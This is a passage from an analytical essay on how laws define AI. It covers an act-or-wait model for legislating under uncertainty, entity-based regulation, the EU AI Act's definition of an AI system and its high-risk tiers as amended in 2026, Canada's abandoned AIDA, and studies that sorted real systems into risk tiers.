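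Both sides want more testing and reporting, so they are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree mainly about how much to make mandatory before there is enough evidence, and about when there will be enough. Casper and colleagues argue that the milestones in the 2024 article are too vague to settle when the evidence is sufficient, and that researchers had arguably already met the first, a taxonomy of risks. An if-then arrangement would be clearer, provided the parties can agree on the condition. For example, to apply the condition "if a model substantially helps someone make a biological weapon", they would have to decide how much help is substantial.

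### Taking precautions while the question is open

The precautionary principle is to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives applied it to AI by signing a call for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, the signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and no discernible pause followed.

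Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use an economic model to support a more gradual kind of precaution. They find that if society learns about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage from misuse is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can make it best to adopt more slowly, because that progress also increases the potential damage.

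The result depends on where the knowledge comes from. Gans examines the case in which regulators learn about harm by seeing people use AI. Delay then postpones that knowledge, so adopting AI sooner is generally better, especially if society can reverse the decision. Both models could be right about different harms. Regulators may not discover how a recruitment tool treats unusual applicants until employers use it. But a laboratory can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before anyone releases it, and learning this through use would be too dangerous.

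Precaution still requires a definition. Anyone following the 2023 letter would have had to decide whether a model that wrote better code than GPT-4 but knew less history was "more powerful". A rough boundary may be good enough for a six-month pause, or for a company that adds safeguards before it knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A rough boundary is harder to defend if the precaution has no end date.

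### Adopting a provisional definition

A legislature can instead write the best definition available and arrange to revise it, which follows Collingridge's advice fairly directly. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that a definition can become inaccurate after the legislature adopts it, because companies may split a high-risk system into parts or relabel it to avoid a threshold. Paz therefore recommends that regulators treat each rule as an intervention, monitor its effects, and revise it.

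Some proposals apply this idea to whole institutions. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has suggested that governments license private bodies to oversee AI developers. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his proposal as deliberately temporary, because a different system may be appropriate once people know more about the risks.

A promise to revise is of little use unless somebody can act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites a test from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, who argue that a staged decision preserves a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses and a meaningful decision still to make. For legislation, this means that somebody must have the power to change the definition, a mistake must not be ruinous in the meantime, and the review must be able to lead to a change. A clause that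 only requires a report after three years does not meet these conditions.

The best reply is Dickinson's discussion of "ossification", in which American agencies often avoid updating their rules because they have to follow so many procedures and face so much legal and political risk. They rely instead on informal guidance, which is less transparent and accountable. A revision clause might therefore exist for years without anyone using it. Frequent revisions create a different problem, since companies have to keep adjusting to new definitions.

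### When acting early is worth the risk

A simple model can show how much depends on whether revision works. Suppose that a legislature can define a term now or wait until it knows the correct definition. If it waits, there is a chance *q* that AI causes harm *H* in the meantime. If it acts, it averts that harm, but there is a chance *p* that its definition is wrong. A wrong definition costs *E* before anyone corrects it, and revising it costs *R*. There is also a chance *s* that the revision fails and the definition stays in force, which causes a lasting loss *L*. Acting now is better if

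*qH* > *p*(*E* + *R* + *sL*).

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from acting. *E* is the loss from what the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics.

With the invented values *q* = 0.1, *H* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *E* = 6, *R* = 2 and *L* = 20, waiting has an expected loss of 10. If the probability *s* that revision fails is 0.1, acting has an expected loss of 0.5 × (6 + 2 + 2) = 5, so the legislature should act. If *s* is 0.8, the expected loss from acting rises to 0.5 × (6 + 2 + 16) = 12, so the legislature should wait. The two choices have the same expected loss when *s* is 0.6.

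The model makes two main assumptions, one favoring acting and the other favoring waiting. The first is that acting averts all the harm, but a wrong definition may well miss some of the dangerous systems. If a wrong definition averts only half of the harm, acting is worth 7.5 instead of 10, and it is better than waiting only if *s* is below 0.35. The second assumption is that waiting produces a correct definition. If the later definition might be wrong too, with the same drawbacks, waiting looks much worse.

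| Assumption | Acting now is better if *s* is |
|---|---|
| Acting averts all the harm, and the later definition is correct | below 0.60 |
| A wrong early definition averts only half of the harm | below 0.35 |
| Any early definition averts only half of the harm | below 0.10 |
| The later definition has a 10% chance of being wrong | below 0.85 |
| The later definition has a 20% chance of being wrong | at any value |

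The last two rows favour acting because a legislature that waits may suffer the harm and then make the same mistake anyway, which is quite likely if it learns little while it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly argues that waiting keeps a firm's options open but doesn't teach it how to use the technology, whereas a small pilot does. A government could use reporting duties as its pilot.

Keeping options open has value when a decision is irreversible, an idea that *Metis AI* (2026) traces to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who called it "quasi-option value" in 1974. The idea can support waiting, because a law may be hard to repeal, or acting now, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Climate policy involves the same conflict. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in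 which waiting can be best when knowledge improves fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action gains value when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

Some views about the danger make *s* irrelevant. If *H* is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 100 from waiting and at most 14 from acting. If *H* is 100 but *q* is only 0.01, the expected loss is 1 from waiting and at least 4 from acting. Between these extremes, the disagreement is mostly about *s*. Dickinson and a supporter of revision clauses could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions, because he expects laws to become hard to change and the supporter expects legislatures or agencies to correct them. Casper and colleagues can worry less about *s*, since their process rules should make mistakes less damaging. If *E* falls to 1 and *L* to 5, the expected loss from acting is only 3.5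 even when revision fails eight times in ten. The rules would then be worth adopting if they averted slightly more than a third of the expected harm.

Unlike the danger of future AI, *s* is open to study now. Researchers can check how often lawmakers corrected a definition of an earlier technology after learning that it was wrong. *s* probably varies between definitions. If Crootof and Ard are right about who presses for changes, it is lower for definitions that are too broad than for those that are too narrow.

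### Avoiding the disputed term

A legislature may be able to avoid some of this risk by regulating something easier to define. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, advises lawmakers not to use "AI" to determine what a law covers. He sets six requirements for a legal definition: it should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last one.

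Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and then name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it. A law could combine these, for instance by covering police facial recognition systems built with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. But Schuett judges that all three kinds of definition leave out some systems that need regulation, and that only definitions based on applications avoid covering too much.

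The disputed words can also reappear in the new definitions. For automated decision-making, Schuett borrows a definition that requires decisions "without human involvement", which leaves open whether an official's two-second approval of each decision counts as involvement. He defines recursive self-improvement as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". This would plausibly cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself, which is surely not what worries people about recursive self-improvement.

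Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They see problems with rules triggered by a model's properties or its use. A compute threshold requires lawmakers to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. If the trigger is a dangerous capability, developers have a reason not to look for it. Laws on use can apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it might have applied to a small business advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

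Their sample law would instead cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on certain kinds of AI research and development. They compare this with financial regulation, where a bank's duties often depend on its size, because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. An entity-based law could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee. It could avoid the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, since a covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities it had found in any of its models.

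In the act-or-wait model, this approach is meant to reduce both the chance of error and the need for revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their spending to change more slowly than AI models do, and think legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. This is plausible, but their trigger does not avoid disputed terms completely, because it counts only spending on research that aims at abilities such as reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that definitions based on human-like capabilities apply best to hypothetical future technologies, while those based on technical function include more of the technologies in use. A company near the $1 billion line could therefore argue that some of its research has a more modest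 aim, though this would be difficult for a company that spends ten times as much on general-purpose models.

Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among the five to ten American firms concerned. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer for smaller developers, whose cheaper models may acquire dangerous capabilities, but argue that entity-based rules would still be useful for the leading companies. The rules also do little for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a small vendor's recruitment tool, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan leave to other laws.

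By August 2026 three American states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The US executive branch was also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. An article in Lawfare explains that the organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and that a developer could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, and the article proposes designing the body's governance to reduce that risk. Its designers will also have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

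## How the EU AI Act defines an AI system, autonomy and high risk

In 2019, Schuett advised against using the word "AI" to define what a law covers, but the EU AI Act does so. If a product does not meet the Act's definition of an "AI system", none of the Act's rules on systems apply to it, whatever harm it might do. If it does, its provider (the company or public body that develops it and markets it under its own name) still has to work out which risk tier it belongs to.

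### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that developers had made with at least one technique from a list, and that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people encode facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them
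- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission could have amended the list through a delegated act. This is a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects.

With a list, a company could usually tell whether the law covered its product. But the statistical group included a lot of ordinary data analysis, and the Council dropped that group from its version of the bill in December 2022. Parliament preferred to follow the OECD, which published a revised definition in November 2023. The final Article 3(1) is very close to the OECD's wording, with one notable change. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved both features into the definition itself, so a system apparently has to have them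 to qualify.

### What the seven elements exclude

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Element | The Commission's explanation | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that compute | Almost nothing |
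| Varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | Can learn while in use | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer encoded or that people can deduce from its behaviour | Nothing obvious |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Traditional software that only carries out human instructions |
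| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces one of these four broad types | Little, because of the words "such as" |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data or other software | Hardly anything that produces an output |

The Commission calls autonomy a "necessary condition" for being an AI system, but a system meets it by producing an output that nobody specified exactly from data a person typed in. A pocket calculator seems to pass this test, since someone who enters 17 × 23 does not tell it to display 391. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, a law firm's commentary, makes a similar objection about Microsoft Word, which runs without continuing intervention from Microsoft. At one point the guidelines require a "reasonable degree" of independence but don't explain how much is reasonable. Autonomy in this sense is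 an ability of the system rather than a permission or a pattern of use, and too little of it is required to distinguish an AI agent from a spreadsheet.

The word "infers" therefore has to distinguish AI from other software. In a narrow sense, nearly every program infers, because it derives an output from an input. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, as a description of how developers built the system. On this reading, they must have used machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based approach. These are two of the three groups from the 2021 list, now in the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) instead of an annex.

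A spam filter that has learned from labelled e-mails clearly qualifies as an AI system, and so does an early expert system for medical diagnosis, even though people wrote all its rules. Yet the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". Presumably the expert system differs because it combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. Linklaters objects that all computer programs use logic, and the guidelines do not specify how much a program must combine rules to qualify.

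### "Limited capacity" and the excluded methods

The guidelines also exclude four kinds of system that may be able to infer in a narrow way: systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing systems, systems based on classical heuristics and simple prediction systems. Examples include a sales dashboard and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The Commission excludes these systems because they have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output", but it gives no measure of this capacity and no threshold.

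It does give a few clues, but they concern different things. One is age, since long-established use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing. Another is performance, since a system is outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could do as well. Purpose also seems to matter. A machine learning model that speeds up a physics simulation of the atmosphere is outside, apparently because it only makes an established calculation more efficient, but the same kind of model would be inside if it learned to recognise tumours.

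The guidelines' treatment of chess is hard to explain on any of these grounds. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula. The guidelines exclude it as a classical heuristic, but they also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely by search. This contradiction is harmless because nobody needs the AI Act to regulate chess programs, but a similar one affects people who apply for loans.

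### A logistic regression that scores borrowers

Logistic regression is a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of facts. Suppose that a bank fits one to its past loans and, with invented numbers, gets

*z* = −2 + 0.9*m* − 0.03*y*

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *m* is the number of payments that the applicant missed in the past year and *y* is the applicant's income in thousands of euros. For someone who earns €30,000 and has missed no payments, *z* is −2.9 and the probability of default is about 5%. With three missed payments, *z* is −0.2 and the probability is about 45%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%.

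This program appears to meet all seven elements. It turns facts into a score that no person specifies. Its objective is to fit the past loans as closely as possible, and it learned its weights from loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", which matches the guidelines' description of supervised learning. The score is a prediction, and it affects the applicant when the bank refuses the loan.

The bank's lawyers could still rely on the exclusion for mathematical optimisation, which mentions linear and logistic regression. The passage is awkwardly worded and might exclude regression itself or only systems that make regression run faster. Strictly speaking, logistic regression is a model that statisticians fit using an optimisation method, rather than an optimisation method itself. The lawyers could add that lenders have used regression for decades. The exclusion for simple prediction would help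 them less, because its examples are mostly averages, and an average doesn't distinguish a 5% risk from a 45% one.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, rejects the bank's reading. ICCL points out that the guidelines contrast adjustments that make a system run more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". It argues that using regression to decide who gets a public benefit involves adjusting a decision-making model, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. ICCL also accuses the Commission of contradicting the recitals, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling, and argues that any one of the three should be enough. It calls the argument from long use "bizarre" because a method's age has nothing to do with whether it infers.

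ICCL is probably right about the bank. The legislators put credit scoring on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a court that looked to the purpose of the law would be reluctant to exclude a common method of doing it. Otherwise a bank could avoid the high-risk duties by choosing an older method, even if it refused applicants for the same reasons. But the bank has an arguable case, and the guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. It would not have arisen under the 2021 proposal, whose list of AI techniques included statistical approaches.

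ICCL published its criticism on 7 February 2025, days after the guidelines first appeared. The version the Commission formally adopted on 29 July 2025 still contained the passages ICCL had quoted.

The Commission's defence is that the definition matters less than it seems, because the "vast majority" of AI systems carry no duties under the Act. Linklaters criticises the guidelines but largely agrees on this point. It describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep" and expects that the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI. For other uses, it considers the question mostly academic. This reasoning works for dashboards and spam filters, but not for credit scoring, which the Act regulates heavily and which a bank can do with a one-line logistic regression formula. Linklaters suggests that the Commission could have presumed, for the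 time being, that only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. That would have removed many doubtful cases, but it wouldn't have settled this one, because people also disagree about whether logistic regression is machine learning or statistics.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The Act's two strictest tiers cover prohibited practices and high-risk systems. Prohibited practices include certain kinds of social scoring, inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons, and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend partly on training compute, and the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

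Even the prohibitions contain unsettled terms. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manipulative system is illegal only if it "materially" distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Enforcers will have to decide how much impairment is appreciable.

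A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is through product safety law. The system must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and the law on that product must require an outside body to assess it. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, which include credit
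- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The term "safety component" was also unsettled. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that the original definition was not clear enough for providers and risked making too many systems high-risk. The amended Act specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not count, unless their failure would endanger people. Software that detects a hand in a lift door is therefore a safety component, while software that learns when to send the lift to the ground floor is not, provided that its failure would only keep people waiting.

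This is a clear case of legislators correcting a definition, and they did so before the duties that depended on it began to apply. The change mostly narrowed the law, as one would expect from Crootof and Ard's account of who presses for changes. The same regulation did not change the definition of an AI system.

Annex III has its own exemption, in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision, a phrase much like the one Colorado adopted in 2026. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which means automatically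 using personal data to evaluate, for example, their finances or performance at work, never qualifies. This rules out the bank's regression, so whether it is high-risk depends only on whether it is an AI system.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Before marketing the system, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 regulation reduced the information it must register. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but they may have no reason to until somebody complains.

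### Why agents strain the scheme

Both the Annex III list and the exemption depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition works well for a program that only scores borrowers, but less well for an AI agent, which has no specific context until a customer gives it a task.

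The office assistant that reads e-mail and searches files can reach a high-risk use during a single conversation that its provider knows nothing about, with no change to the software. For example, a manager asks it to sort job applications by position, which is probably a narrow procedural task. She then asks it to correct the spelling in her interview notes, which improves work she has already done. Next she asks for a one-paragraph summary of each candidate. That might be preparatory, or it might be profiling if the summaries describe some candidates as more reliable than others. Finally she asks which three to interview, which is a high-risk use.

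Under the strict reading in the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that markets the assistant for general use would have to meet the high-risk requirements for recruitment, and perhaps for credit, examinations and border control too, even if most customers use it only to book meeting rooms. This reading applies especially where a system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. As agents become more capable, more of the uses in Annex III become feasible for each one.

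Alternatively, the provider can clearly exclude high-risk uses in all its materials. A customer that still uses the assistant to rank applicants may then have changed the assistant's intended purpose, in which case the customer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider would normally have to supply documents and technical help, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties could therefore fall on a firm of ten people that has no access to the underlying model and is less able to perform them than the original provider.

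*Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists complex and agentic systems among the subjects that the Commission's draft addresses, so the Commission is aware of the problem. But guidelines cannot replace the concept of intended purpose, because the Act itself sets out that concept.

The 2026 regulation takes a different approach in its new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot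 defend itself merely by pointing to the product's intended purpose.

Legislators could extend this approach to agents, for instance by making a provider responsible for stopping its agent from ranking job applicants unless the provider has met the high-risk requirements. The approach suits systems with many uses much better than relying on intended purpose does. But people would have to argue about what is foreseeable and which safeguards are adequate, and those questions would probably be harder to settle for recruitment, which is usually legal, than for material that is banned outright.

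### Where the Act requires people to understand AI

Two articles of the Act legally require human understanding of AI. Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. The article applies to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) of all AI systems, whatever their risk tier. Even a company that uses only low-risk AI has this duty, so the Commission's defence of the broad definition is slightly overstated.

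Originally, companies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, and had to work out for themselves what was sufficient. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council wanted to make the article purely voluntary, while Parliament wanted more prescriptive wording. Under the compromise, companies must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Parliament and Council justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

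An employer could probably comply by giving its recruiters a course on how the ranking tool works, what errors it makes and whom those errors may harm. The training has to take account of the employees' knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system and the people they use it on, so a general video about chatbots might not be enough. The Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance. But no employee has to pass a test, and a company could meet the duty even if some of its staff learned almost nothing. The legislators removed the unsettled word "sufficient" and regulated the company's effort instead.

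Article 14 is more demanding, but it covers only high-risk systems. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 regulation postponed the application of Article 14 but did not amend its text. It also allows the Commission to limit the article for some regulated products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

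Article 14 calls for practical understanding. A loan officer needs to know, for example, that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country and have no payment history there, and she needs to recognise such applicants. She doesn't have to know why the weight on missed payments is 0.9. Nobody could explain every calculation in a large neural network to the person overseeing it, so a duty to understand the system at that level would be impossible to meet. A simple formula does not automatically satisfy Article 14 either, because the officer can read the bank's whole equation and still not know when it goes wrong.

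Article 14 does not specify how to check whether an overseer has understood the system. A regulator could give loan officers twenty old applications, five of them with scores known to be wrong, and count how many of the five they catch. Or it could accept a manual and a certificate of attendance as evidence. The two checks would probably give very different results for an official who approves each decision after two seconds. A technical standard might specify which check to use, but the European standards bodies have not yet published one on human oversight.

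### Duties that arrived before their definitions

The legislators expected guidelines and standards to fill these gaps in time. The definition of an AI system, along with the prohibitions and Article 4, began to apply on 2 February 2025, a few days before the Commission published its explanation of the definition. The delay was much longer for high-risk systems.

| What companies were waiting for | Original date | What happened |
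|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | The first appeared in October 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | Legislators moved them to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Legislators moved them to 2 August 2028 |

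The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. The one that appeared in October 2026 concerns quality management, and the European Parliament's timeline lists the others as still in development. Standards matter because the law presumes that a provider that follows them complies with the corresponding requirements, a protection that guidelines don't give.

The Commission said it needed more time to incorporate comments from companies and others into the guidelines. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the delay as one of the main reasons the Digital Omnibus passed so quickly. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

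Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the postponement. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, gives 8 July, after a vote in Parliament on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lists 8 July as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. By then, a company that had trusted the original date had paid for nearly all its preparations, an expense it could have avoided by betting on a delay.

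The final guidelines do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that disagrees should be ready to explain why in writing.

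The postponement may have a lasting effect, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. Moving the date to December 2027 therefore exempts Annex III systems that reach the market during the additional sixteen months. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the bank recalculates its weights every year from new loans, somebody will have to decide whether that is a significant change in design.

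How easily the EU can correct a mistake in the Act depends on where the mistake is. The Commission must review the Annex III list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add, amend or remove uses by delegated act under certain conditions. It can also change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption. But it has no such power over Article 3(1), which defines an AI system. The 2021 proposal would have let it update the list of techniques, but the final Act dropped both the list and that power. If the definition proves wrong, the Commission can reinterpret it in non-binding guidelines, the Court of Justice can interpret it once a case reaches it, or the legislators can amend the Act. In the act-or-wait model, *s*, the chance that revision fails, is therefore probably much higher for the definition than for the list of high-risk uses.

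### Canada's undefined "high-impact system"

Canada tried to make its central term, "high-impact system", easy to revise by leaving the criteria to regulations that the government would write later. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required those responsible for such systems to assess and mitigate risks, among other duties. Its definition of AI listed neural networks, genetic algorithms and machine learning, but added "or another technique", so it did not limit which techniques counted.

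This design had advantages. The government planned to spend about two years after the bill's passage consulting on the regulations, and could have changed them afterwards without a new act of Parliament. It could also have delayed the duties if the criteria were late. The EU had set its dates in the statute, so when the guidance fell behind, legislators had to pass another law in a hurry.

The disadvantage was that members of Parliament had to debate duties without knowing who would bear them. Neither a bank nor the people it refused could tell whether its credit scores were high-impact. Critics also objected to leaving such an important choice to the government. In autumn 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have written seven classes of high-impact system into the bill, including systems used in employment, health care and policing.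 This would have made the bill's approach much more like the EU's Annex III.

The House of Commons never voted on the amended version. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. The immediate cause was a political crisis unrelated to AI, though the bill might have passed earlier if its supporters had spent less of the previous two years explaining what it would cover.

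## Studies of people sorting AI systems into risk tiers

The AI Act's unsettled terms cause more trouble the more real systems lie close to a boundary. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk, and that compliance would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

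The Commission's staff arrived at this range without counting systems, because legislators had not yet decided which uses would be high-risk. They reasoned that a tier meant for exceptional cases should cover no more than 5% to 15% of applications. They used the range to scale down an estimate of about €3 billion for regulating all AI, so each additional ten percentage points would add roughly €300 million. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, objected in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the draft defined high-risk systems expansively. He wanted Parliament's own impact assessment unit to produce a substitute assessment.

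### Company systems under the draft texts

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, checked the estimate against real systems while the Act was still a draft. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), its staff took 106 systems from a public library of examples, all of them used in ordinary company departments such as purchasing, accounting and human resources. They judged 19 to be high-risk (18%) and 44 low-risk (42%). One, a face recognition system at an airport, was possibly prohibited. They could not decide about the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

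Systems in some departments were much harder to classify than in others. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. appliedAI discussed its results with officials from the EU institutions, and reported that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. It expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk tier anyway, to be safe. If both predictions were right, many companies would have taken on duties that the law's drafters did not intend them to have.

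### German start-ups under the final Act

A much larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), sorted the products of 628 German AI start-ups. A language model searched the web for each company's products and listed 2,451 uses. Five models from different developers then assigned each use to a tier, following instructions written by AI experts and lawyers. Each use received the tier with the most votes, or the lower tier if there was a tie. Two experienced reviewers independently checked the results and discussed any case where either disagreed with the models. Each company then received the tier of its riskiest use.

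The researchers could not classify 69 of the companies. They classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as having only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. The models had put 197 companies (35%) in the high-risk tier, but the reviewers moved 49 of them to low risk and six to transparency duties, and moved none into the high-risk tier.

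The institute concluded that the high-risk share significantly exceeds the Commission's estimate. But the Commission's estimate was a share of applications, while the institute's figure is a share of companies, and a company with several products has several chances to be high-risk. The start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the share of companies with at least one high-risk use would be

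1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%.

The true share of uses could therefore fall within the Commission's range. It is probably higher than 7%, because a company that makes one medical product is likely to make others, but how much higher cannot be calculated from the figure for companies. The researchers also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), for example for narrow procedural tasks, which would have removed some companies from the high-risk tier.

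The start-ups are also not a representative sample of all AI, so the high-risk share of all AI could be higher or lower than theirs. They had applied to join a list of German AI start-ups or been nominated by partners such as venture capital firms, and they had to be no more than about ten years old and use AI heavily. The list leaves out the products of large, established companies and the software that banks, hospitals and public authorities build for themselves. Its high-risk companies were concentrated in fields such as health, transport and human resources.

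### Missing facts and unclear law

An assessor may be unable to classify a system because they don't know enough about it or because they don't know what the law means. Better documentation would solve the first problem but not the second. Both problems appear in each of the two appliedAI studies.

| System | What made it hard to classify | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple (2023) | The draft covered AI that allocates "tasks" according to personal traits | An interpretation of "task" |
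| Bank software that looks for money laundering (2023) | The draft covered AI used "on behalf of" law enforcement, and the law obliges banks to look for such crimes | An interpretation of "on behalf of" |
| Software that finds weaknesses in computer networks (2023) | Some customers might run critical infrastructure | Facts about the customers, and a rule on whether the provider has to plan for all of them |
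| Platform that monitors batteries (2026) | It might perform a safety function | Facts about how customers use it |
| Software that tracks people's movements on video (2026) | It might be able to identify them | A fact about the software |

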